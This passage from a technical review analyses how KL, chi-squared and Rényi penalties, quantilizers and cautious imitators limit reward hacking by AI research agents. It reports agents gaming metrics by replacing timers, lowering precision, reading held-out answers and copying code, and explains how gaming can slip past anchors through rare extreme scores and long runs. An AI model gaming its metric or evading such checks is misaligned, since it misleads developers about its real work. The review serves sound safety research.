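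He and colleagues instead propose applying the penalty only where the score is likely to be misleading. When every output is penalized, if two outputs score the same but the reference policy rarely produces one of them, the agent will rarely produce it either, even if it is excellent. So they penalize only the roughly 10% of outputs that their main scoring model ranks much higher than other scoring models do. Using this method on a research agent would require a second way to score its results, and an exploit that inflated both scores would escape the penalty.

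### A guarantee based on correlation

To use the formula, we need to know how often the reference policy games the metric and how much gaming raises the score. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that instead uses the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, along with a measure of how far the agent has moved from that policy.

They measure that movement with occupancy measures. An agent's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

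μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a}]

Here s is a situation, a is an action, t counts the steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The indicator 1{...} equals 1 when the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. An agent's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each situation and action, weighted by the occupancy measure. If the agent makes only one choice, the occupancy measure is the probability that it picks each option.

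Let P be the proxy and T the true reward, both standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation under that policy. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward is P − rT. Under the reference policy, it has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².

When the agent moves from the reference occupancy μ₀ to a new one, μ, the mean of P − rT changes by the sum of (μ − μ₀) · (P − rT) over all situations and actions. We can split each term into √μ₀ · (P − rT) and (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two factors, so

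proxy gain − r · true gain ≤ √((1 − r²) · χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀. Rearranging gives the guarantee:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. If the agent raises the proxy by 1 at a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25. That is the worst case, so the agent may have done either better or worse on the true goal than the reference policy would have.

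The made-up task has nearly the same correlation. If an honest success is worth 1 and everything else is worth nothing, r is 0.82 when gaming scores 2. At betas of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the bound guarantees true gains of at least 0.30, 0.70 and −0.12, and the actual gains are 0.39, 0.79 and −0.12. At a beta of 0.5, a quarter of the attempts are gamed, but honest successes have more than tripled, so this isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. At 0.2, the result meets their definition because honest successes have fallen below the reference policy's 9%.

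A weaker correlation makes a positive guarantee harder to reach, despite the 1/r in the bound. The proxy gain can never exceed the square root of χ², so at r = 0.8 the guarantee is positive only if the agent achieves more than 60% of the largest proxy gain its divergence allows. At r = 0.3, it needs more than 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound never rises above zero. An agent that strictly followed the bound on such a task would stay with the reference policy and miss the improvement.

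### Why rare actions and long runs matter

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when an agent favors behavior that is rare under the reference policy. For the agent that always takes a one-in-a-hundred shortcut, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the reference policy takes the shortcut in one run out of ten thousand, the KL divergence only doubles, to 9.2 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to 9,999. A KL penalty therefore stays fairly small even for behavior that experts almost never show.

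Long runs cause another problem. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation the agent reaches, but it doesn't measure how unusual the situation is. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. A policy gives slightly less insulin with each dose than the reference policy would, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that in multi-step tasks almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a true improvement. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, such a penalty is equivalent to one that also accounts for unusual situations.

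This distinction matters for research agents because they take hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent opens the held-out answers once and then trains a model in the normal way. It has departed from the reference policy at one step, so a penalty averaged over the whole run may barely increase. But the agent spends the rest of the run in a situation that an honest researcher would almost never be in, and comparing occupancy measures could detect this.

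Research tasks provide little of the data that this stronger guarantee requires. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to distinguish situations the agent encounters from those the reference policy encounters. If the reference policy is human expert behavior, this would take many complete records of experts doing comparable research. Estimating the correlation would require judging the true value of a sample of those projects, and that value can take years to become clear.

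Even a good estimate of the correlation reveals little about rare exploits. If the reference policy in the made-up task gamed 0.01% of the time instead of 1%, r would be 0.998. The metric would look nearly perfect on experts' work, but an agent that optimized hard enough could still use the exploit. The bound also covers only agents that stick to actions the reference policy might take, so it doesn't apply to a truly new method, whether a discovery or an exploit.

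### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a kind of anchor whose protection doesn't depend on how much gaming raises the score. A quantilizer ranks the actions an expert might take by their expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the expert was to take it. When q is 1, it imitates the expert, and as q approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action the expert would ever take. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

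The guarantee follows from a lemma that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states explicitly. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Here Q is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and D is the expert's. If no action's harm is negative, multiplying both sides by that harm and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expert's. Choosing from the top 10% multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100.

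When gaming scores 2 in the made-up task, the top 10% of attempts are the 1% that are gamed and the 9% that succeed honestly. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 so succeeds honestly 90% of the time and games 10% of the time, which is far better than any KL-penalized agent can do when gaming scores double. The quantilizer would do the same if gaming scored 1,000, because only the ranking of attempts affects what it does. A KL-penalized agent facing that score would game in more than 99% of its attempts even with beta at 100.

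But a quantilizer limits gaming only if q is well above the expert's gaming rate. If the expert games 1% of the time and q is 0.01, the quantilizer keeps only the gamed attempts and so games every time. That is 100 times the expert's rate, the most the bound allows.

A KL penalty sets a comparable limit only if scores lie within a fixed range. The policy that maximizes the penalized score then makes any output at most exp(range/beta) times as likely as the reference policy does, where beta is the weight on the penalty. For a range of 2, that factor is 7.4 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.2. Open-ended metrics such as speedup have no such limit, and the danger of gaming is greatest when the metric's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

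Among strategies that multiply the reference policy's probability of any action by at most a given factor, none achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Exceeding that factor for even one action weakens the guarantee, since all the hidden harm might lie in that action. For the same reason, Carey warns against agents that add a score for results to a score for resembling the expert and then pick the action with the highest total. Such an agent can always choose the same rare action, with no limit on the harm. The best policy under a KL penalty avoids this particular problem because it spreads its probability over many outputs.

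### Do research tasks fit the quantilizer's assumptions?

Carey splits performance into the score that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Quantilizers give the best guarantee if the hidden part can only lower performance and experts' hidden losses average at most k. Expected performance is then at least the expected score minus k/q. In the made-up task, gaming has a hidden loss of 2 points and the expert games 1% of the time, so k is 0.02. With q at 0.1, the expected score is 1.1 and k/q is 0.2, so the guarantee is 0.9, which is exactly the rate of honest success.

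The assumption about experts is fairly natural. As *When to use quantilization* explains, people may forget to write some failures into a score, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. In research, whether the assumption holds depends on how often experts game their own metrics. If experts often report the best of many runs, in a field whose metric rewards doing so, staying close to their behavior does little to prevent this. The quantilizer also has to sample from what experts would do, and a model that imitates them imperfectly may game its metric more often than they would.

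The assumption that research has no large hidden benefits is harder to accept. The Muon optimizer, for example, proved useful far beyond the speedrun it came from. If experts' work contains such rare benefits, they can offset serious hidden losses on average, and a quantilizer might then drop the benefits and multiply the losses. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or plain optimization gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The blog post leaves open whether any important real task fits the favorable case. A narrow task, such as speeding up one function without changing its output, seems more likely to fit than an open-ended project.

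Long tasks are a problem for quantilizers too. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of 20 steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as the expert would. MIRI similarly reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions by treating the hidden harm as an unknown penalty within the reward, and shows that the resulting policy can be computed efficiently. But the extension essentially assumes that penalties at different steps are independent. Research often violates that assumption, because one leaked test set affects every later experiment.

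Applying the quantilizer to whole runs keeps the limit at 1/q. To do this, a developer could have the reference policy carry out a hundred complete projects, rank them by the metric and pick one at random from the top ten. This takes a lot of computing power, and the result can be no better than the best of the hundred.

### Going far beyond the experts

All of these guarantees weaken as the agent departs from expert behavior, even when the change is an improvement. Suppose the reference policy would make a certain breakthrough in one run out of a million, and the developers want an agent that makes it in half its runs. The agent has to make the breakthrough 500,000 times as often. For a quantilizer, q can then be no larger than two in a million, so the limit on expected harm is at least 500,000 times the reference policy's expected harm. The chi-squared divergence is at least about 250,000,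 so the correlation bound guarantees an improvement only if the metric gain is enormous or the correlation is almost perfect.

The KL divergence, by contrast, can be as low as 6.2 nats, which means a penalty of only about 0.6 points when beta is 0.1. But a KL penalty weak enough to allow the breakthrough also allows an equally rare exploit that scores as high.

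## Theory: how gaming can get past an anchor

An agent can have a small KL divergence from its reference policy and still game its metric. It might game very rarely but get an enormous score when it does. It might do things to which a model of the experts assigns some probability but which the experts themselves would never do. Or, on a long task where the KL limit is meant to allow thousands of small departures, it might make one large departure instead.

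### Rare outcomes with enormous scores

An agent that does something unusual only occasionally pays little for it in KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain outcome once in a million attempts, and the agent raises this to 1%. The divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

If that outcome scores 10,000 and typical scores are near zero, the average score rises by 100. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is 0.008 points. Even with beta at 1,000, the penalty would be about 82 points, still less than the gain.

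Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such bargains have no limit when scores are heavy-tailed. Pick a high threshold t and let p(t) be the reference policy's probability of exceeding it. Now raise that probability to c/t and leave everything else in proportion. Each of these outcomes is worth more than t, so the average score rises by at least about c. The cost is at most

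(c / t) · ln(1 / p(t))

With an exponential tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence stays about the same wherever we put the threshold. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. For example, if p(t) is 1/t³ and c is 100, the KL divergence is 0.22 nats at a threshold of 10,000 and 0.003 nats at a threshold of a million. If p(t) were e^(−t), it would be about 100 nats at both thresholds.

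If the true value of the research has a light tail, a policy that diverges very slightly from the reference policy has almost the same average true value, so the metric can climb without limit while the research gets no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't help here because its normalizing constant Z is infinite at every beta.

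This outcome is possible but not inevitable. Kwa and colleagues point out that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think training is more likely to raise the score and the divergence together, in which case true value may rise too. They also prove that if the metric's errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering beta raises true value without limit. Their proofs apply to a language model writing text, where each word has a deterministic effect. They don't cover experiments with random results, which research agents run all the time.

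The independence condition matters as much as the tails. Suppose true value is normally distributed, and the metric is exact for unusually good or bad results but has large random errors for ordinary ones. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have light tails, but nearly all of the highest scores will still belong to ordinary results with large errors, so selecting harder on the score no longer yields better research. Gaming probably violates independence in a similar way, because an agent that has found an exploit has less need to do good work.

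### Speedup, accuracy and learned scores

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so changing the outcome of 1% of attempts can raise the average by at most one percentage point. Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so it grows without limit as the measured new time approaches zero. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write faster programs for graphics chips, reports a median speedup of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120 on 250 tasks. Those gains may all be real, and one large maximum doesn't establish a heavy tail. But exploits can be much more extreme on a metric where honest work can score 120 than on accuracy.

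Agents have found exploits of this kind. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for similar programs, automated checks rejected 14.5% of submissions (589) as exploits. The most common exploit, at 6.4%, was computing with less numerical precision than the task required, which probably brings only a modest gain because the program still does the work. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions so that they reported artificially short times, which can make the reported speedup almost arbitrarily large.

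No real metric is strictly heavy-tailed, because an agent can produce only finitely many outputs and a clock has a smallest unit. But the argument still holds if an agent can reach scores far above honest ones. Chatbots may not be able to reach such scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found roughly normal distributions in most of their tests, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for text that would score unusually high. The best they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would move the chatbot 13 nats from its anchor and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. They did not test research metrics, so the greater concern about speedup rests on general reasoning rather than measured tails.

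### Capping scores or probability ratios

The simplest repair is to cap the score of each result. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) trains models to write programs for AMD graphics chips, and its reward for a speedup of s is

min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5)

This reward reaches its limit at a speedup of 4, so a faked speedup of 1,000 earns no more than a genuine speedup of 4. Most speedups during training were well below the cap, and the cap's exact value made little difference. Reducing the influence of extreme scores may also improve honest performance. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), rewards for reaching set milestones produced substantially faster programs than rewards proportional to speedup, with similar rates of correct code. Raw speedups are noisy, which may explain the difference.

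The cap has to apply to each result. If developers cap the agent's average score instead, a few extreme results can bring the average up to the cap. After that, the agent gains only by reducing its divergence, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that every near-optimal policy has almost no improvement in true value. They also warn against capping when the true goal is itself heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

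A second repair leaves the scores unchanged and limits how many times more likely any outcome can be under the agent than under the reference policy. With a limit of 100, the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome can rise only to one in 10,000, which adds 1 point to the average instead of 100. Quantilizers impose this kind of limit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a softer version. They replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios:

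D_α(π ‖ π₀) = ln E[(π(x) / π₀(x))^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

The average is over the agent's outputs, and the order α is greater than 1. This becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. In the one-in-a-million example, the divergence is 0.08 nats under KL, 4.6 nats at order 2 and 9.2 nats at infinite order.

Under a limit on Rényi divergence of order 2, the best policy drops every output that scores below some threshold and weights the others by how far they exceed it. An extreme score therefore raises an output's probability only in proportion to that excess, whereas under a KL penalty the probability would grow exponentially with the score.

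Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence limits the gain in average score, as long as the score's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³. A limit on the divergence of order 2 works for any score with finite variance, including the 1/t³ example. The average score can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, and Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so a limit of 1 nat allows a gain of at most about 1.3 standard deviations. Neither result guarantees that a higher score reflects better research.

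Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model whose scores they had raised to powers as high as ten, which kept the ranking but made extreme scores much more influential. Quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Some of that stability may come from a stricter penalty for the same change in behavior, since every run used a beta of 1 and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence at these orders.

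### An imitator is not the expert

Even a well-chosen penalty compares the agent with a model of the experts, and an agent can stay close to the model without staying close to the experts themselves. Suppose experts never replace the timer, but the model does so with probability 1% and otherwise matches them. If the agent behaves exactly like the model, its divergence from the model is zero. The experts' divergence from the model is also small, at ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But the agent's divergence from the experts is infinite, because it sometimes replaces the timer and they never do.

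Ordinary imitation training reduces the divergence of the experts from the imitator. It heavily penalizes the imitator for ruling out something experts do, but hardly penalizes it for leaving a little probability on things experts don't do. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can be a serious problem even for an ideal imitator. The paper's imitator is Bayesian. It starts with every computer program that could describe how the expert acts, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes the expert. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

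1. Choose an event that is simple to describe and has never happened in the demonstrations, such as a project's first use of a newly released chip.
2. Take any program that describes the expert. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event and afterwards pursues a near-maximal score by any means.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers a description of the event, a description of the score, and instructions for searching for a good strategy. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
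4. Because the event has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions about every demonstration. No amount of data from before the event can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now pursue the score. An agent that does the same has a divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats over the rest of its run.

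The agent's total divergence from the imitator is limited because most of it occurs when the agent switches to score-chasing. After a few steps, the imitator's weights shift toward the programs that predicted score-chasing, so the imitator starts to predict more of it. If Δ is 300 bits, the total divergence is at most 208 nats, however long the run lasts. In an experiment with a real language model, Cohen and colleagues saw a similar one-time divergence, under a total limit of only 20 nats.

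More demonstrations help very slowly. The amount of data does not appear in the bound. It matters only because the simplest events gradually happen, so the trigger has to be a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "step number 10¹⁰⁰" takes very few symbols to write down, but no dataset will ever contain that many steps.

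That result is less alarming for an agent that runs for 16 hours, since an event in the remote future can't trigger anything during the run. The risk depends on whether something both simple and new happens in that time. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. New situations seem even more likely in research, because its purpose is to get into them.

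The theorem has other demanding assumptions. The ideal imitator is not computable, and a language model only loosely resembles it. The agent must be able to work out a near-maximal strategy, and its divergence allowance must be large enough to let it switch to that strategy. A strict limit on total divergence would block a switch that really requires 208 nats. The conclusion matters only if near-maximal scores require gaming, which is plausible for a metric with a known exploit but less so for one where honest work can score near the maximum.

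### Imitators that are too certain

Neural networks can fail in the opposite direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) trained networks to imitate experts at controlling simulated robots. For each situation, a network predicted an average action and a variance. The variance was appropriately small near the demonstrations, but it collapsed to almost zero away from them, where the network had the least training data.

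An overconfident imitator, one whose variance is too small, makes the KL penalty very large. If the agent's average action differs from the imitator's by d and the imitator's variance is σ², the divergence includes the term d²/(2σ²). When d is 0.5, that term is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 125 at a variance of 0.001. The agent then has to copy the imitator's guess even where that guess is poor. When Rudner and colleagues kept the average actions fixed and shrank only the variance, the penalty and the training gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

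Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, agents anchored to this model succeeded nearly every time. When the anchor kept the same average actions but took its variances from a neural network or an ensemble of several, success peaked at about 20% and later declined.

So how an imitator behaves away from its data depends on how it was built. Neither result necessarily applies to language models, which choose words instead of joint angles and learn from far more varied data than a few dozen demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues' experiment suggests that language models allow simple behavior that is unlike an expert's, though it involved one model in a conversation task.

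The two papers' remedies also conflict. A Gaussian process helped the robots by loosening the anchor in unfamiliar situations. The robots were rewarded for achieving the actual goal, such as opening a door, so exploring could make them better at it. If an agent can game its metric, loosening the anchor in unfamiliar situations gives it the freedom that Cohen and colleagues warn about. An overconfident imitator isn't a safeguard either, since its confident guess may be nothing like what an expert would do.

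### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes that in unfamiliar situations the imitator should ask the expert rather than guess or stay open to many possibilities. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

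Suppose that under one plausible hypothesis, the expert's next step is to run the tests with probability 70% or edit the code with probability 30%, and under another, each has probability 50%. The imitator runs the tests with probability 50%, edits the code with probability 30%, and asks the expert the other 20% of the time. It never takes an action that has zero probability under any plausible hypothesis.

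This lets a limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator also limit its divergence from the expert. As long as the true description of the expert is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the expert. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for inclusion is low enough. For example, if it starts with a weight of one in a thousand and the threshold is one in 100,000, it stays in permanently with probability at least 99%.

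A low threshold also means more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum. But with the numbers above and only two possible actions, the bound on that sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is too large to be useful in practice. The imitator did much better in a toy example, where it stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million hypotheses and asked for help about 487 times over 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the occasions that called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

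Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of any bad event that would be unlikely under the expert. The bound shrinks slowly as the event becomes rarer, roughly as the inverse cube of a logarithm of the event's probability under the expert. It is therefore useful for things experts essentially never do, but much less useful for something they do once in a million times.

Nobody has built such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where failure could be catastrophic. Taking the minimum protects only if the models disagree where their predictions are unreliable, and in the robot experiments ensembles did not fully prevent overconfidence. The guarantee also assumes that the set of hypotheses includes the true expert, but a practical model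 class is unlikely to include the expert exactly.

For research, the bigger drawback is how much of the expert's time this takes. An agent doing new work would often face situations where plausible hypotheses disagree, so it would ask the expert most often when the research was most original.

### Long tasks

Long tasks can defeat the penalty even when the reference policy is the expert and every score is modest. The divergence over a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the agent's runs. If the agent always takes an action that experts take one time in a million, that action adds ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the divergence. A limit that seems strict, such as an average of 0.001 nats per token, allows 100 nats over a run of 100,000 tokens, which is enough for seven such actions.

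Gaming can take a single action, as it did in at least half of the HackBench records. An agent that opens the test answers once, and otherwise behaves exactly like an expert, diverges from the expert by only 0.00014 nats per token on average.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on whether it uses the total divergence or the average per token. With beta at 0.1, the penalty for the action is 1.4 points if it uses the total, however long the run is. If it uses the average, the penalty is 0.00001 points and shrinks further as runs get longer. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence for this reason.

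A strict limit on the total still allows occasional gaming. With 10 nats for the whole run, the agent can take the one-in-a-million action in about 76% of runs. With 1 nat, it can do so in about 10%. These figures are for the worst case, where the agent uses the entire allowance on gaming. In practice, honest improvements use some of it too.

Honest improvements are also spread over the whole run. If working better than the reference policy takes 0.001 nats per token, the agent uses up a total limit of 10 nats after 10,000 of the run's 100,000 tokens. A limit tight enough to make gaming rare may therefore stop the agent from learning much.

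Limiting each step separately doesn't solve this, because gaming can consist of many fairly ordinary decisions, such as listing the files, opening a folder, reading a script and loading a dataset. If an exploit takes 20 such decisions and an expert would make each one half the time, the expert would complete the whole sequence about once in a million attempts. But an agent that always completes it departs from the expert by only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, at each step.

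Task length matters more here than the one-in-a-million rate, because an allowance set per token grows in proportion to the length of the run. Even if experts gamed only once in a trillion times, gaming would use 27.6 nats of an allowance of 100.

### Whether the agent finds the exploit

The arguments above show that some policies can game the metric while staying close to the anchor, but training still has to find them, because it can only reinforce what the agent tries. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt and training samples 100,000 attempts, the chance that it appears at all is only about 10%.

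An enormous score is also easy to notice. Whenever the reward jumps sharply, *CUDA-L1* has a separate model check whether the code exploits the scoring. This check suits the heavy-tail problem, where an exploit needs an extreme score to be worthwhile. It is less useful on long tasks, where reading the test answers might raise accuracy by only a few points.

A capable agent doesn't have to find an exploit by chance, because it can read the scoring code and work one out. SOL-ExecBench rejected 14.5% of submissions, so agents clearly find some exploits. But exploits this common are evidence that reference policies can have a high gaming rate, not that training uncovers very rare behavior.

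*Kevin* (2025), another project that trains models to write programs for graphics chips, shows how the starting model affects gaming. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the existing implementation instead of writing a faster one. The developers think this happened because the model could rarely write a correct program, which left copies as nearly the only attempts that earned a reward. They switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model as a "stronger prior". That model still gamed some tasks by optimizing the trivial operations and leaving the slow ones untouched, and the developers had to tighten the automatic checks.

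### Why closeness alone can't identify gaming

Most repairs to an anchor change how distance is measured or what it is measured from. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a limit on what any such penalty can achieve when an automatic check accepts some wrong answers. Suppose programs A and B both pass the tests, but one is correct and the other exploits a gap in the tests. The training record is the same whichever program is correct, so a penalty that relies only on that record pushes the agent toward the same program either way. If the penalty reduces gaming when A is correct, it reduces correct work when B is, and vice versa.

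The proof assumes that the reference policy is the same in both worlds. That is fair for an arbitrary reference, but the case for anchoring to experts is that their behavior is evidence of which program is honest. If experts write A far more often than B, that is a reason to think A is the honest one. So the result doesn't refute anchoring, but any knowledge of which program is honest has to come from the experts, not from the penalty. Moya and colleagues also describe how anchoring can increase gaming when the agent already games less than the reference policy, because it restores the reference policy's higher ratio of gamed to correct answers.

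The proposed alternative is to audit some of the accepted answers and use the verdicts to correct training. In simple simulations and in a language model, this reduced gaming and increased correct answers even when the audits covered only part of the output. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward, and the audits must be accurate. The guarantee does not cover an auditor who consistently misses one kind of exploit, which would leave that exploit in place.

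## Training experiments that vary the anchor

Several groups have trained models under different anchors, or under none, and measured the true outcome as well as the metric. They studied chatbots, summarizers, simulated controllers and a tiny network that multiplies single digits, but no research agents. In settings this simple, researchers can compute the true outcome or approximate it closely, which they can rarely do for research.

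### How true reward rises and falls

Much of this work builds on an experiment in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied how far a model can optimize a learned score before real quality suffers. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used labels from this model to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized language models against those smaller models. The reference policy was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on answers that people had written.

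As a model moved away from the reference policy, the smaller reward model's score kept climbing, but the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these formulas:

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

best of n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The second method involves no training. The model writes n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

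Developers can also use the formulas to work out their room for error. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Going slightly past the peak therefore loses little gold reward, but going to ten times the peak's divergence leaves the model worse than it was before training, even though the metric has improved throughout.

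Larger reward models and more comparison data made the decline less severe. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than a 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty and varied its strength. The gold reward still depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but this achieved no more than stopping an unpenalized run at the same point. The penalty also raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds, a penalty helps only developers who know roughly where to stop, which they can't learn from the metric.

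A later experiment suggests, by contrast, that a penalty of well-chosen strength can improve on early stopping alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to follow instructions and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. The penalized models beat reference answers more often than the unpenalized ones: 16.9% against 12.8% for the smallest, 27.6% against 21.7% for the middle one, and 52.8% against 44.2% for the largest.

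*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fit these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments used as the true outcome. Models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. A tight anchor may therefore push a model toward cruder ways of raising its score, perhaps because crude changes need little divergence.

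### Penalties on actions and on situations

Laidlaw and colleagues argue from theory that a penalty should count unusual situations as well as unusual actions, and that chi-squared divergence should protect against gaming better than KL divergence. They tested both ideas in four realistic settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In a diabetes simulation, the proxy gave the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. For a chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true goal.

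The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
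| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic speed up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The usual penalty, based on KL divergence from the base policy's actions, prevented such failures in every simulation. But in the pandemic and diabetes simulations, the agent did practically no better than the base policy it was meant to improve on.

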